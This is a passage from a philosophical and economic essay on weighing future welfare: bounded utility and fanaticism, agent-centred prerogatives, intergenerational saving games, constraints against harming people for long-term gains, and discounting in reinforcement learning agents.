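|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion lives | 0.004 | 0.0000002 | 0.001 |
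| 1 trillion lives | 0.004 | 0.0002 | 1 |
| $10^{15}$ lives | 0.004 | 0.2 | 1,000 |
| None ($10^{24}$ future lives) | 0.025 | 200 million | 1 trillion |

Capping utility at the value of a trillion lives is enough to rank bednets above preventing pandemics. To rank them above AI safety, the cap has to be below about 4 billion lives, fewer than the number of people alive today. A planner with that cap would think saving eight billion people only about twice as good as saving two billion, if everyone not saved were certain to die.

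The ceiling has a larger effect on futures that are both enormous and unlikely. A one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system contributed $10^{18}$ lives to one of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates. With a ceiling of a trillion lives, it would contribute at most 1,000.

### A separate term for people alive now

To favour the present even when later gains are certain, the planner has to treat the people alive now differently. She could add up their welfare, $A$, without any limit, and apply the ceiling only to the welfare of everyone who comes later, $F$:

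$$V = A + K\left(1-e^{-F/K}\right).$$

With $K = 10^6$, no benefit to later people could justify taking more than a million units from people alive now, even if the benefit were certain and lasted for ever. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth at most 10,000 units for its benefit to later people, plus its benefit to people alive today.

This does protect the present, but it gives up the impartiality that made equal weights attractive. If later people are certain to have ten million units between them, a unit for someone alive now outweighs 22,000 units for people born later, including a child born tomorrow. The more later people there are and the better their lives, the less it matters if one of them suffers.

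The planner's successors will disagree with her, as they would if she used a discount rate that falls over time. By 2060 many of the people she counted in $F$ will be alive. A planner who uses the same formula then will count them in $A$ and undo plans made at their expense.

### The devil's tickets

Even without a special term for the present, a bound on utility has a drawback. Imagine a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability 99.9% as high, and so on. Every trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, her ticket offers $10^{50{,}000}$ years, but it has less than a one in $10^{21}$ chance of working, so she will almost certainly die that night.

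Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that anyone who evaluates risky options must accept at least one of these:

- *Timidity*: sometimes no increase in a prize, however large, makes up for a tiny fall in the chance of winning it.
- *Recklessness*: any certain good, however large, is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough good. This is nearly the same as what other philosophers call fanaticism.
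- *Intransitivity*: one option can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

An agent with a bounded utility function is timid. With a ceiling of a million years, she would make seven trades and stop with a 99.3% chance of ten million years. She would refuse any number of extra years if getting them lowered that chance by another 0.1%.

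Timidity also affects modest and unlikely prizes, so it isn't enough to defend it by saying that ten million years is already so much. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose the raffle is changed so that winning saves 10,000 lives, except that in one win out of a hundred the mechanism fails and saves only 999. This is surely an improvement. Now repeat the change, each time multiplying the main prize by ten and saving one fewer life if the mechanism fails. After 1,000 changes, the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of saving $10^{1{,}003}$ lives and nothing otherwise. For some raffle of this kind, a timid agent must judge the last version no better than the first. The agent must therefore reject at least one change that, if the raffle is won, almost certainly multiplies the lives saved by ten and at worst saves one fewer.

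An agent with a bounded utility function can also be extremely cautious about an ordinary coin toss. Suppose the utility of ten billion years of happy life is very close to the upper bound, and the agent must choose between two bets. The first gives ten billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives $10^{80}$ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The agent prefers the first bet.

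### Distant galaxies

Her choices can also depend on welfare that has nothing to do with them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a distant galaxy, which nobody here can affect, contains 30 million units of welfare. Otherwise it contains none. The planner can fund one of two projects:

- The large project produces $3 \times 10^{19}$ units here if the galaxy is full, and nothing if it is empty.
- The small project produces 30 million units here with a probability of one in $10^{13}$, and only if the galaxy is empty.

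The large project offers a trillion times as much welfare with a trillion times the probability. Yet with $K = 10^6$, the planner should choose the small one, which is worth about ten times as much to her. If the galaxy is full, total utility is already so close to the ceiling that nothing she does here can add much. Beckstead and Thomas use a case with this structure, and add that wonderful events in remote galaxies long ago would hardly make it unimportant to help hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty.

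The exponential formula avoids part of this problem. Welfare that the planner already knows about, in any amount, multiplies all her possible gains by the same factor, so it never changes her ranking. With most other bounded functions, even known facts about welfare in ancient Egypt could reverse a choice made today.

But the formula puts no floor on utility. If total welfare is ten times $K$ below zero, utility is about $-22{,}000K$. The planner would then give up any amount of welfare to avoid a one-in-ten-thousand chance of such a history, which is fanaticism about bad outcomes. Adding a floor would fix that, but then further suffering would hardly matter once things were bad enough. Beckstead and Thomas find this even less plausible than a ceiling, since an extra year of misery doesn't seem less bad because so much misery came before it.

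A ceiling doesn't rule out all long shots either. They imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that earlier generations also lived well, though a few conspiracy theorists claim that the past was terrible and the records were falsified. The government can choose a policy that modestly benefits everyone alive if the historians are right, or one that helps a few people if the conspiracy theorists are right. Neither policy does anything otherwise. If the historians are right, total utility is already near the ceiling, so the benefit to everyone adds almost nothing. The government may therefore have to choose the policy that works only if the conspiracy theorists are right. For the same reason, bednets mattered only if humanity dies out.

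### Is fanaticism any better?

An unbounded utility function has its own problems. In the St Petersburg game, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of welfare, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. A player who maximises expected welfare therefore values the game above anything she could win from it. If she could trade her winnings for a new game after playing once, she always would, even though the new game is no better than the first.

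Beckstead and Thomas show that a similar problem arises for every fanatical theory, including those that don't use expected values. They also argue that a fanatic will prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. Suppose our descendants are almost sure that infinite welfare is impossible, and they can either build a utopia or research ways to get infinite welfare. If they were fanatics, they would probably spend nearly everything on the research and continue until they were completely certain it would fail.

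Ord objects to a ceiling for the same reason he objects to discounting, which is that it changes our values in finite cases too. The value added by an extra happy life would depend on how many others there were. He can use hyperreal numbers to compare gambles like the St Petersburg game without imposing a ceiling, but this doesn't avoid fanaticism. On his account, any real chance of an eternity in heaven is worth more than the St Petersburg game, which is worth more than any finite good.

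A planner who is unsure whether value has a ceiling may end up a fanatic anyway. Suppose she gives 99% of the weight to the bounded function with $K = 10^6$ and 1% to plain summing. The $10^{-10}$ chance of $10^{15}$ units is worth almost nothing under the bounded function and 100,000 under plain summing, so its overall value is about 1,000, against 1 for the sure unit. Beckstead and Thomas prove that this happens whenever a weighted sum includes an unbounded theory, and they treat it as a problem for this way of handling moral uncertainty. The planner could instead act on the theory she finds most likely, but she would then ignore a theory she thought 49% likely.

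They are not inclined to give up transitivity, but they think it is fair to take doing so more seriously as a way out. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a response to their paper, proposes that we stop using formal decision theory when values become huge, since people managed without it for most of history. This is reasonable advice for someone approached by the devil. It is less useful to someone deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction, because the values at stake are huge and she still needs a way to decide.

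### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. His example is a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria or fund research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of letting infinitely many happy minds exist in the distant future. Wilkinson thinks the research is the better option even if that chance is one in $10^{100}$.

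Wilkinson argues that multiplying all the prizes by the same number shouldn't change which option is better. The bounded agent violates this. With $K = 10^6$, she prefers a 50% chance of 3 units to 1 unit for certain, but she prefers 1 million units for certain to a 50% chance of 3 million. Wilkinson accepts that people may do this with money, because extra money becomes less useful, but he thinks it makes no sense to say the same about moral value itself. A defender of the ceiling can reply that the function describes how much risk to accept and doesn't change the value of each unit. That explains the agent's preferences, but the defender must then accept much more caution for large stakes than for small ones.

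His most ingenious argument concerns the Bronze Age civilisation of the Indus Valley, about which archaeologists still know little. Suppose an agent refuses to swap one sure unit of welfare for a $10^{-10}$ chance of any prize, however large, and would refuse no matter how much welfare the valley had contained. Suppose also that she is extremely uncertain about that amount, on a scale of at least ten billion units, with a fair chance of even more extreme values. One extra unit then hardly affects the chance that total welfare reaches any given level. If the prize is large enough, the gamble raises that chance by more, whichever level we pick.

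An option that gives at least as good a chance of reaching every total, and a better chance of reaching some, *stochastically dominates* the other. It is very hard to deny that such an option is better. The agent should therefore take the long shot, even though she knows that she would refuse it after enough digging, whatever she found. Wilkinson considers this deeply irrational. (The exponential formula gives her no answer at all here, because the chance of an extremely bad past makes the expected utility of both options minus infinity.)

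The Indus Valley never had enough people to create that much uncertainty, but other inhabited planets might. Wilkinson cites Tarsney's argument that our uncertainty about them is wide enough for stochastic dominance to require taking chances as small as one in a billion. If that is right, a bounded utility function must recommend many choices that look fanatical or else violate stochastic dominance.

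Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, finds neither the argument from distant places nor the one about the Indus Valley persuasive. The first relies on the principle that if two options are equally good, adding the same unaffected background to both should leave them equally good. Russell uses a coin toss and the St Petersburg game to prove that fanatics can't accept this principle either.

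Suppose you can choose to play the game only if a coin lands heads or only if it lands tails. The two options are equally good. Now suppose that, whichever you choose, people far away will receive the prizes from the same game if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If you choose to play on heads, there is a half chance that no one gets anything and a half chance of the game with doubled prizes. If you choose to play on tails, the game takes place exactly once however the coin lands.

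| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total if you choose heads | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| Total if you choose tails | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |

Choosing tails is now better, even though the background was the same for both options. So if we accept stochastic dominance, the principle that was supposed to lead to fanaticism is inconsistent with fanaticism. Fanatics also face a problem like the Indus Valley one. A player who would swap any winnings from one St Petersburg game for a new game knows in advance that she will prefer the new game, yet the two games are equally good now.

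Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, accepts that the simple version of the argument from distant places fails, but maintains that the argument can be saved by restating its premises. For example, the principle about backgrounds could be limited to gambles with finitely many possible results, which excludes the St Petersburg game but still supports fanaticism. But if events in ancient Egypt are irrelevant to our choices, it is odd for them to become relevant when a gamble has infinitely many results. Both fanatics and their opponents have to let unrelated events matter in some cases, so the argument is weaker evidence for fanaticism than it first seemed.

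### Ignoring very small chances

A planner could leave welfare unbounded and ignore very small probabilities. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of it.

The simplest rule ignores any outcome with a probability below some threshold. It fails because a 50% chance of ten happy years covers countless slightly different lives, each extremely unlikely, so the planner would have to ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas improve the rule by setting aside only the best and worst outcomes, up to a small probability at each end, say one in 100,000. The planner then uses those outcomes only to break ties.

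This still leaves an abrupt cutoff at the threshold. The planner values a chance just below it of creating $10^{80}$ lives no more than a chance just above it of creating one. Above the threshold, she is as reckless as before. If the threshold is 0.00001, she would give up any certain good for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize. A ceiling on utility makes the planner more cautious when more is at stake. With $K = 10^6$, the bounded agent gives up one certain unit only for a chance better than one in a million, and 1,000 certain units only for a chance better than about one in a thousand.

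Smith argues that some tolerance is unavoidable because people can't calculate probabilities exactly, and that a rule that lets them ignore outcomes with no chance of happening should also let them ignore those with almost no chance. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin of error too, which would let people ignore chances twice as large, then three times as large, until they could ignore everything.

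Monton argues that because we live only once, we needn't always choose the highest expected value. Doing so works out well for someone who makes the same choice many times, but nobody lives long enough to expect an extreme long shot to succeed. Wilkinson answers that morality concerns how the world goes, and many people face such choices. If eight billion people each took an independent gamble with a $10^{-10}$ chance of success, there would be about a 55% chance that at least one succeeded. This reply doesn't help with a chance of one in $10^{100}$, or with extinction, where everyone's efforts affect the same outcome.

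Ignoring small chances may not answer the argument from extinction. If humanity has a five-in-six chance of surviving, survival is too likely to ignore, and a donation that makes it slightly likelier still counts in full under the improved rule. To dismiss the donation, the planner has to ignore the small chance that *her own money* makes the difference. But then ten million people might each refuse to give $100 because it almost certainly won't matter, although together their $1 billion would reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100,000.

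### Are human values bounded?

In the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay against discounting, one commenter said that utility had to be bounded somehow, though not necessarily by discounting. Yudkowsky replied that building a machine with a bounded utility function would be a grave mistake. If your own values have no upper limit, he argued, such a machine could do infinite damage, because it would stop pursuing improvements that still matter to you. He thought people should instead work out how to deal with unbounded functions.

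Another commenter asked why he assumed that anyone's values were unbounded. A third thought that unbounded utility functions work worse than he believed, and pointed to a notation for writing extremely large numbers in a few symbols. Someone could use it to promise a prize so large that, without a bound on utility, it would outweigh even extreme doubt about the promise.

Yudkowsky's objection holds only if its premise does, so the commenter was right to question that premise. The evidence for a ceiling on utility is mixed. Most people would refuse the $10^{-10}$ gamble, which suggests a ceiling, but people are bad at judging small probabilities. Wilkinson cites an experiment in which some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss, which no sensible ceiling explains. Many people also think that saving twice as many lives is twice as good, however many lives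 are involved, which rules out a ceiling.

Someone who decides her values are bounded still has to specify the bound. On the figures used earlier, AI safety ranks ahead of bednets for any bound above about 4 billion lives.

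## How much sacrifice can the future demand of people alive now?

Discount rates and ceilings on utility change how a planner ranks outcomes. She could instead weight all times equally, accept the resulting ranking, and deny that people must always bring about the best outcome.

Suppose the people in period 1 could give up 1,000 units so that everyone after them gains 1 unit for ever. With equal weights, history goes better if they do. Someone can accept this and still think the sacrifice would be admirable but not required. Similarly, most people think a passer-by may stay outside a burning house, even though history would go better if he ran in to save two strangers.

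The philosopher Samuel Scheffler developed this thought into a theory in 1982. He proposed that each agent may give her own interests up to $M$ times as much weight as other people's, and called this permission an agent-centred prerogative. If $M$ is 10, she may keep 1 unit for herself unless giving it up would bring other people more than 10 units.

### A limit on sacrifice

Nordhaus gave a well-known example of excessive sacrifice in his 2007 review of Stern's work. In the example, a "wrinkle" in the climate will lower everyone's yearly consumption from $130,000 to $129,870, starting in 2200 and continuing forever. Nordhaus calculated that, on Stern's assumptions, people today should accept a one-year cut in consumption from $10,000 to $4,400 to prevent this. He took this result as evidence that Stern's discount rate was too low.

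Cowen and Parfit think a limit on sacrifice doesn't justify discounting. If we believe that no generation has to give up more than a certain amount for later ones, we should apply that limit directly to our decisions. That belief is about how much people can demand of us, and it doesn't imply that later benefits matter less. Suppose that for the same money we could prevent either a disaster that kills 1,000 people in 50 years or one that kills 4,000 people in 100 years. Both options require the same sacrifice from us, so the limit gives no reason to prefer either. Yet discounting at δ = 3% favors preventing the smaller disaster.

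Discounting doesn't reliably prevent the sacrifice either. Rendall (2019), in *Discounting, Climate Change, and the Ecological Fallacy*, changes Nordhaus's example so that people shrink to five inches tall before 2200 and the Earth can hold far more of them. At Nordhaus's preferred rate of 4%, the sacrifice is justified again once the population is roughly 110,000 times today's, even if the later people gain their $130 only once. Scheffler's prerogative has the same weakness, because enough beneficiaries will outweigh any fixed $M$.

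Rendall's solution is a prerogative that no number of beneficiaries can outweigh. It applies only when the beneficiaries will be much better off than the agent whatever she does. He imagines that Britain's National Health Service can spare either Bill a year of severe pain or ten million people a day-long migraine. It intends to treat the migraines, but a computer error leads it to help Bill instead. Rendall thinks treating the migraines would be best, but that Bill may still keep quiet about the mistake.

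He offers two reasons. First, a moral code that required such self-denial would make everyone's life worse, so even someone who judges codes by their results should prefer one that lets Bill keep quiet. Second, people see the world from their own point of view, and we can't reasonably blame Bill for declining to be tortured to spare strangers headaches.

The size of Bill's loss is not what excuses him. In a second case, the health service could cut a year of severe pain to ten months for Bill and for ten million others. If Bill speaks up, he suffers ten extra months, and if he keeps quiet, each of the others suffers two extra months. He still loses far more than any of them, but now they are in as much trouble as he is, so Rendall thinks he has to speak up.

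In *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness*, Rendall also tries to resolve the problem of Koopmans's postponed splurge. He argues that if it were right for us to invest nearly all our income, it would be right for every later generation in a similar position, and everyone would be poor for ever, which no plausible theory could require. This argument works against saving rates close to 100%, but it does little against a rate of one half. In the constant-return model with η = 2, if every generation saves half its income, people get richer by 2% a year. The rule therefore doesn't keep everyone poor, but the first generation still has to live on half of what it earns.

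### Rich and poor today

A limit on how much people must sacrifice for later generations could also let the rich today refuse to help the poor, depending on how we word it. If nobody has to give up more than a tenth of her income, a billionaire may refuse to give more than that to famine relief, just as we may refuse to give up more than that for people in 2200.

Rendall's version doesn't protect the billionaire, since the people who need her help are worse off than she is, but it does protect a poor farmer asked to go hungry so that a million rich people can each have a chocolate. Both results seem right, and they are a good reason to base the limit on who would end up worse off rather than on the size of the sacrifice.

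A multiplier like Scheffler's has surprisingly strict consequences for the rich. With η = 2, an extra pound does 400 times as much good for someone who consumes a twentieth as much as you do, so you would need an $M$ of at least 400 to justify giving her nothing. With an $M$ of 2.5, you would have to keep giving until you consumed only 58% more than the people you were helping, assuming every pound reached them. Anyone who chooses a multiplier to keep sacrifices for the future reasonable should check that they accept what it implies about giving today.

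Cowen and Parfit noted that some later people will be poor, and Rendall argues that we have to distinguish between possible futures as well as between people. It is an ecological fallacy to treat everyone in every future as rich because people will be rich on average. Suppose there is a 1% chance that warming leaves humanity poor for the next 100,000 years, with three billion people per century. That is 30 billion poor people in expectation, and the prerogative to ignore gains to the rich doesn't apply to them.

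Rendall allows us to give our own welfare at most limited extra weight when the beneficiaries would be worse off than we are. The philosopher J. Paul Kelleher describes a volcano that will erupt in 2200 and reduce everyone to the American living standard of 1980, unless we and all later generations accept the standard of 1985. Kelleher suggests that many people would think we may refuse. Rendall can see why, but changes the example so that the eruption would leave everyone as poor as people in Haiti. He thinks we would then have to accept the standard of 1985.

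Rendall's limit works better against the argument from saving than against the argument from extinction. It lets us ignore people whom our savings would make slightly richer, because they will be well off in any case. It doesn't clearly apply to a person who will exist only if we prevent extinction, because whether she is well off depends on our help.

It also protects people alive now only from having to volunteer sacrifices. Rendall thinks the health service would be right to treat the migraines, and could stop a patient from hacking its computers to get her own treatment back. He compares this to taxation, which can be legitimate even if nobody would have had to donate the money. A government that cared enough about people living in 2200 could therefore impose sacrifices that its citizens had a right not to offer.

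### A game between generations

Arrow also wanted to accept that later people count equally while still letting each generation favour itself. In a 1995 lecture, published in 1999, he proposes that each generation maximises a weighted sum in which its own welfare has a weight of 1 and the welfare of every later generation, however distant, has the same smaller weight, β. In Mogensen's kinship argument, the weights instead decline gradually. Arrow cites a survey in which people valued benefits in 100 years only slightly more than benefits in 200 years, which fits his weights better than it fits a constant discount rate.

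The difficulty is that no generation controls what later ones do. Suppose that three generations share 120 units of a good that can be stored but doesn't grow. Welfare is the logarithm of consumption and β is one half. The first generation would like to consume 60 and leave 30 for each of the others. But the second generation gives its own welfare twice the weight of the third's, so it consumes 40 of the remaining 60 and leaves 20. The first generation foresees this, but its best choice in this example is still to consume 60.

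The three generations receive 60, 40 and 20. The first generation cares equally about the second and third and would have preferred them to receive equal shares, but someone who saw only these figures would think that the society gives its generations weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3.

Arrow points out that in an endless future the outcome is more or less what it would be with an ordinary constant discount rate, if the utility function has the usual form with a constant η. He doesn't solve the game, but one case is easy to work out. Let η = 2, so that $u(c) = -1/c$, and let every unit that a generation passes on become $a$ units for the next. If all later generations pass on a share $z$ of what they inherit, a generation that inherits 1 unit and passes on a share $y$ gets a weighted total of

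$$-\frac{1}{1-y} \;-\; \frac{\beta z}{(1-z)(az-1)\,y}.$$

The first term is its own welfare and the second is everyone else's. In equilibrium, the best $y$ for each generation is the $z$ that the others choose, which gives

$$az^2-(1-\beta)z-\beta=0.$$

Let $a$ = 4, a return of about 4.7% a year over 30 years, and let β = 0.4.

| | Share this generation passes on | Share later generations pass on |
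|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (β = 1) | 50% | 50% |
| What each generation wants (β = 0.4) | 39% | 50% |
| What happens in the game (β = 0.4) | 40% | 40% |

Consumption then grows by 60% per generation instead of doubling. A planner who multiplied welfare by 0.64 for each generation of delay, a pure time preference of about 1.5% a year, would choose the same path. Judging by that path, the tenth generation from now seems to have a weight of about 0.01, although people alive today give it 0.4.

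Arrow took this game from a 1968 paper by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak. The scientific background to Phelps's Nobel Prize (2006) illustrates it with a parent who cares equally about her child and her grandchild, and so wants the child to save more than the child will choose to. Phelps and Pollak showed that a government could make every generation better off, by that generation's own standards, by forcing them all to save more. In the example above, a rule that every generation passes on 45% is as good for the first generation as inheriting about 2% more, and later generations gain more than that. The first generation would lose if it alone passed on 45%. Equal weights imply a rule of 50%, which would leave the first generation slightly worse off than having no rule.

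Arrow concludes that the game provides a foundation for positive pure time preference. I think it shows only how a society could come to behave as though it had such a preference, since nobody in the game believes that the tenth generation deserves a weight of 0.01. The weight is that low because no generation can bind the next, and every generation would welcome at least some extra saving if the others had to do it too. A government adviser should therefore treat the saving path as a problem to fix, much as she would treat overfishing.

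The weight β also fails to rule out the sacrifice that worried Arrow most, for an investment that only the first generation can make and that produces perishable goods for ever. As with any fixed minimum weight, the permanent gain still outweighs the sacrifice. Later generations can't run down this investment, so the game between them doesn't change this result. Humanity's survival is similar, since it isn't a stock of goods that the next generation can consume.

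Even the bias towards the present depends on the assumption, in Arrow and in Phelps and Pollak, that only one generation is alive at a time. *Second-best national saving and growth with intergenerational disagreement* (Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders, 2014) models young and old people living at the same time, under a government that adds up their preferences. The old care about the young but not vice versa, and both care about people in the future. Today's old people therefore get less weight than the old people of later periods, so the government wants to postpone consumption. If this effect is stronger than people's neglect of their descendants, the government will welcome rules that commit its successors to slower growth.

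### Saving until institutions are secure

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls sets a limit on saving without using weights. He asks what saving rule people would choose if they didn't know which generation they belonged to. They would not want to belong to a poor generation that has to give up most of its income for richer ones, or to a generation whose ancestors saved nothing.

His answer is the just savings principle, under which each generation saves at a rate that suits its circumstances, and poor societies are expected to save less than rich ones. Saving is meant to build and maintain just institutions, such as courts, schools and a fair political system. Once these are secure, people no longer have a duty to add to capital. They must still preserve what they inherited, but they may consume everything beyond that. If a society at this point has £100 of capital that earns 4%, it may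 spend the whole £4, whereas Ramsey's planner with η = 2 would have it save £2.

The just savings principle protects rich generations more than poor ones, because early generations still have to save for people who will live better than they do. Rawls accepted this unfairness as unavoidable, since goods can move only forward in time. The principle also seems too lenient once a society's institutions are secure. It wouldn't require such a society to give up one day's income to spare all later people a painful disease, although some other duty might.

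Rawls's view is harder to apply to extinction. A generation that must pass on just institutions presumably has to protect them from nuclear war and pandemics. But Rawls gives no way to decide whether a society with a one-in-a-thousand chance of destruction per century has secure institutions, or how much it should sacrifice to halve that chance.

### Whom does a prerogative protect?

Greaves and MacAskill think people can have prerogatives and still have a duty to put the far future first. They argue that people ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively small, and the option violates no serious constraint. They believe the most important decisions people face today meet these conditions.

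The argument is strong when it concerns money that someone will give away anyway. A donor giving away $100 loses the same amount whether she spends it on bednets or on preventing pandemics. Her prerogative lets her keep the money, but it gives her no reason to prefer bednets. The child who would otherwise die of malaria isn't making the decision, so has no prerogative to exercise.

A limit on sacrifice mainly protects people who have something to give. In *Moral Demands and the Far Future* (2021), Mogensen makes a related argument that philosophers have misunderstood how demanding utilitarianism is. It seems to require the rich to improve the long-term future, rather than to give to people in extreme poverty as philosophers usually assume, and this duty would override any duty to help people who are badly off today. A critic who wants to protect a child with malaria needs to show that the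 child has a claim on the donor's help, for instance because rich countries caused some of the poverty or because people owe special care to those in immediate danger.

A popular way to limit the demands of charity is to require only a fair share from each person. If everyone in rich countries contributed to ending extreme poverty, each share would be modest. A fair-share limit doesn't help with Ramsey's saving problem, where the demand is extreme even if everyone complies, because investment keeps producing more than it costs. It helps more with extinction risk, as long as the cheapest projects are few and a small contribution from everyone would pay for them.

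### Injuring people for later gains

Many philosophers think that harming people to benefit future generations needs a much stronger justification than failing to save them, even if the same number of people die. A donor who funds pandemic research instead of bednets fails to save a child, whereas a government that tests a dangerous vaccine on prisoners without their consent, to make later generations safer, injures people. These philosophers accept constraints, which are rules against harming people even when the harm would produce more good overall.

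A prerogative permits someone to do less than the best, while a constraint forbids certain ways of bringing about the best. Scheffler accepted prerogatives but doubted that anyone could justify constraints. The philosopher Shelly Kagan objected that if I may give my own interests ten times their normal weight, then without constraints I may seemingly injure a stranger whenever I gain more than a tenth of what he loses.

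Rendall replies that nobody could accept a principle that let others harm them when the harm also makes the world worse. That rules out injuring strangers for profit, but not injuring them when the total gain is larger than the loss. People alive now have to fear this second kind of harm from a planner with a long future in mind, so they need a constraint that holds even when harming them would produce the best outcome.

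Moral constraints against harming people protect future people too. If our pollution will injure people in 2200, we would be causing the harm, so we can't defend polluting merely by saying that we don't have to make large sacrifices to help them.

Longtermist authors often say that their view leaves moral constraints in place. Greaves and MacAskill limit their argument about duty to cases where no serious constraint applies. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill writes that concern for the long term doesn't justify violating people's rights. He argues that calculations favouring harmful acts are almost never correct in practice, and that doing harm is plausibly wrong even when it would have the best results.

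The practical argument is stronger than it may sound. Suppose someone could steal $1 million and spend it on preventing pandemics, with a 10% chance that the theft comes to light and costs the cause $20 million in donations. The cause would gain $1 million but face an expected loss of $2 million. This holds whether the future contains $10^{14}$ people or $10^{24}$, because the number of people multiplies the gain and the loss equally. Nordhaus worried that low discount rates could justify wars to prevent shifts in power in the distant future. Rendall replies that starting such wars is often more dangerous than not starting them.

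But this reply depends on the odds of discovery. If the thief were sure that nobody would ever find out, the calculation would favour stealing, and only the constraint itself would rule it out.

### Do constraints survive unlimited stakes?

No benefit to future people, however large, could outweigh an absolute constraint against harming anyone. But almost everything people do carries some risk of harming someone. A government that may never risk killing someone can't build a road. If it may impose small risks, it needs a cutoff for how large a risk is acceptable, and many risks that each fall below the cutoff can together make a death almost certain.

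Most people who believe in constraints therefore think they give way when enough lives are at stake. Perhaps it is wrong to kill one person to save five, but permissible to kill one to save a million. Suppose a planner applies this threshold to expected lives, including those of people who will exist only if humanity survives. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, $100 spent on preventing pandemics is worth 200 million lives, so the planner would be permitted to kill one person to secure 50 cents for pandemic prevention. On their restricted estimate, it would take $5 billion. A person's protection against being killed shouldn't vary by a factor of ten billion with guesses about how many people will settle the galaxy.

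Raising the threshold doesn't help much, because any fixed number is small compared with a large enough future. Someone who wants constraints to last has to change what counts towards the threshold. She could borrow from the person-affecting view and count only people who would otherwise be killed. With eight billion people alive, a harmful act would then have to lower the chance of imminent extinction by at least 1 in 8,000 to save a million lives in expectation. The $1 billion of AI safety spending that Greaves and MacAskill consider lowers it by 1 in 100,000, too little to justify killing anyone.

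She can combine this rule with equal weights, because it governs when people may do harm, not how outcomes are ranked. The drawback is that she has to forbid a harmful act even when it is the only way to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000, while agreeing that the world would almost certainly be better in expectation if someone did it.

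## Should an artificial agent weigh all times equally?

In reinforcement learning, an artificial agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Its designer usually sets a discount factor, γ, which determines how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward counts for 1% less with each step of delay, while γ = 1 makes the agent weigh all times equally.

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (2017), Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues showed that the discount factor γ can completely change an agent's behaviour. Their simulated agent could take 4 units of reward immediately or wait six steps for 1,000. With γ at 0.4 or below, it always took the 4 units and collected 792 over 200 steps. With γ at 0.6 or above, including γ = 1 (no discounting), it always waited and collected 33,000.

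### Agents that wait for ever

Equal weights did no harm in that experiment, because the agent gained nothing by waiting longer than six steps. Now suppose an immortal agent gets nothing until it presses a button. If it presses at step $t$, it receives $1 - 1/t$ at every later step.

Pressing the button at step 10 brings a reward of 0.9 per step, and pressing it at step 11 brings about 0.909. Waiting gives up one step of reward, but the running total is ahead from step 111 on. In general, pressing at $t+1$ beats pressing at $t$ after $t(t+1)$ steps. The long-run average reward is $1 - 1/t$, so it also rises with every delay. An agent that always takes the better option therefore never presses the button and gets nothing, as with the postponed splurge.

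An agent that knew it would run for 10,000 steps would press at step 100 and collect 9,801 units. An immortal agent with γ = 0.999 would press at step 32, and one with γ = 0.99999 at step 317. So any discount ends the wait, but the designer's choice of γ decides when. *Why wait?* (2026) gives a similar result for a single reward that grows by the same amount at each step. At a discount rate of 5%, the agent should take it after 20 steps. (The villagers with one feast to hold would choose year 20.)

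The computer scientist Marcus Hutter described the problem in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which sets out AIXI, his mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. In a passage headed "Immortal agents are lazy", he imagines an agent that earns $l$ days of holiday by working for $\sqrt{l}$ days in a row. If it will live for 110 days, it should work for the first 10 and rest for the other 100. Working for two days and resting for four, over and over, would give it only about 73 days off. A longer life means a longer first stretch of work, and an agent that lives for ever never stops working. (The heading is odd, since this agent never gets a day off.)

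Hutter also explains that average reward doesn't help, because changing the rewards at a finite number of steps doesn't change the average over an infinite future. Maximising that average is therefore a dictatorship of the future in Chichilnisky's sense.

He wasn't sure how much the choice of horizon matters, provided it is long enough, and suggested $2^{2^{16}}$ steps as an example. But an agent with that lifetime would work for about $2^{32{,}768}$ days before its first holiday, so for anyone waiting for results, its lifetime is effectively infinite.

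Another of his options is a horizon that grows with the agent's age, much as a person of 40 may plan for the next 40 years. This avoids choosing a fixed timescale, but it makes learning harder. Some rewards appear only after a long run of apparently bad moves, and an agent has to try such runs to find them. If its horizon is as long as its past, each serious experiment takes a long time relative to its life so far. Lattimore and Hutter prove in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) that with weights of $1/(k(k+1))$ at step $k$, which produce such a horizon, no agent can learn to act optimally, even on average, in every deterministic computable environment. With a constant γ below 1, such an agent exists, though no computer could run it.

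### Which agents keep to their plans?

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, extend Strotz's result about exponential weights to agents whose weights may also change with age. Let $d_t^k$ be the weight that an agent at step $k$ gives to a reward at step $t$. They prove that the agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if, for each $k$, there is a number $\alpha_k$ such that

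$$d_t^k = \alpha_k\, d_t^1 \quad \text{for all } t \ge k.$$

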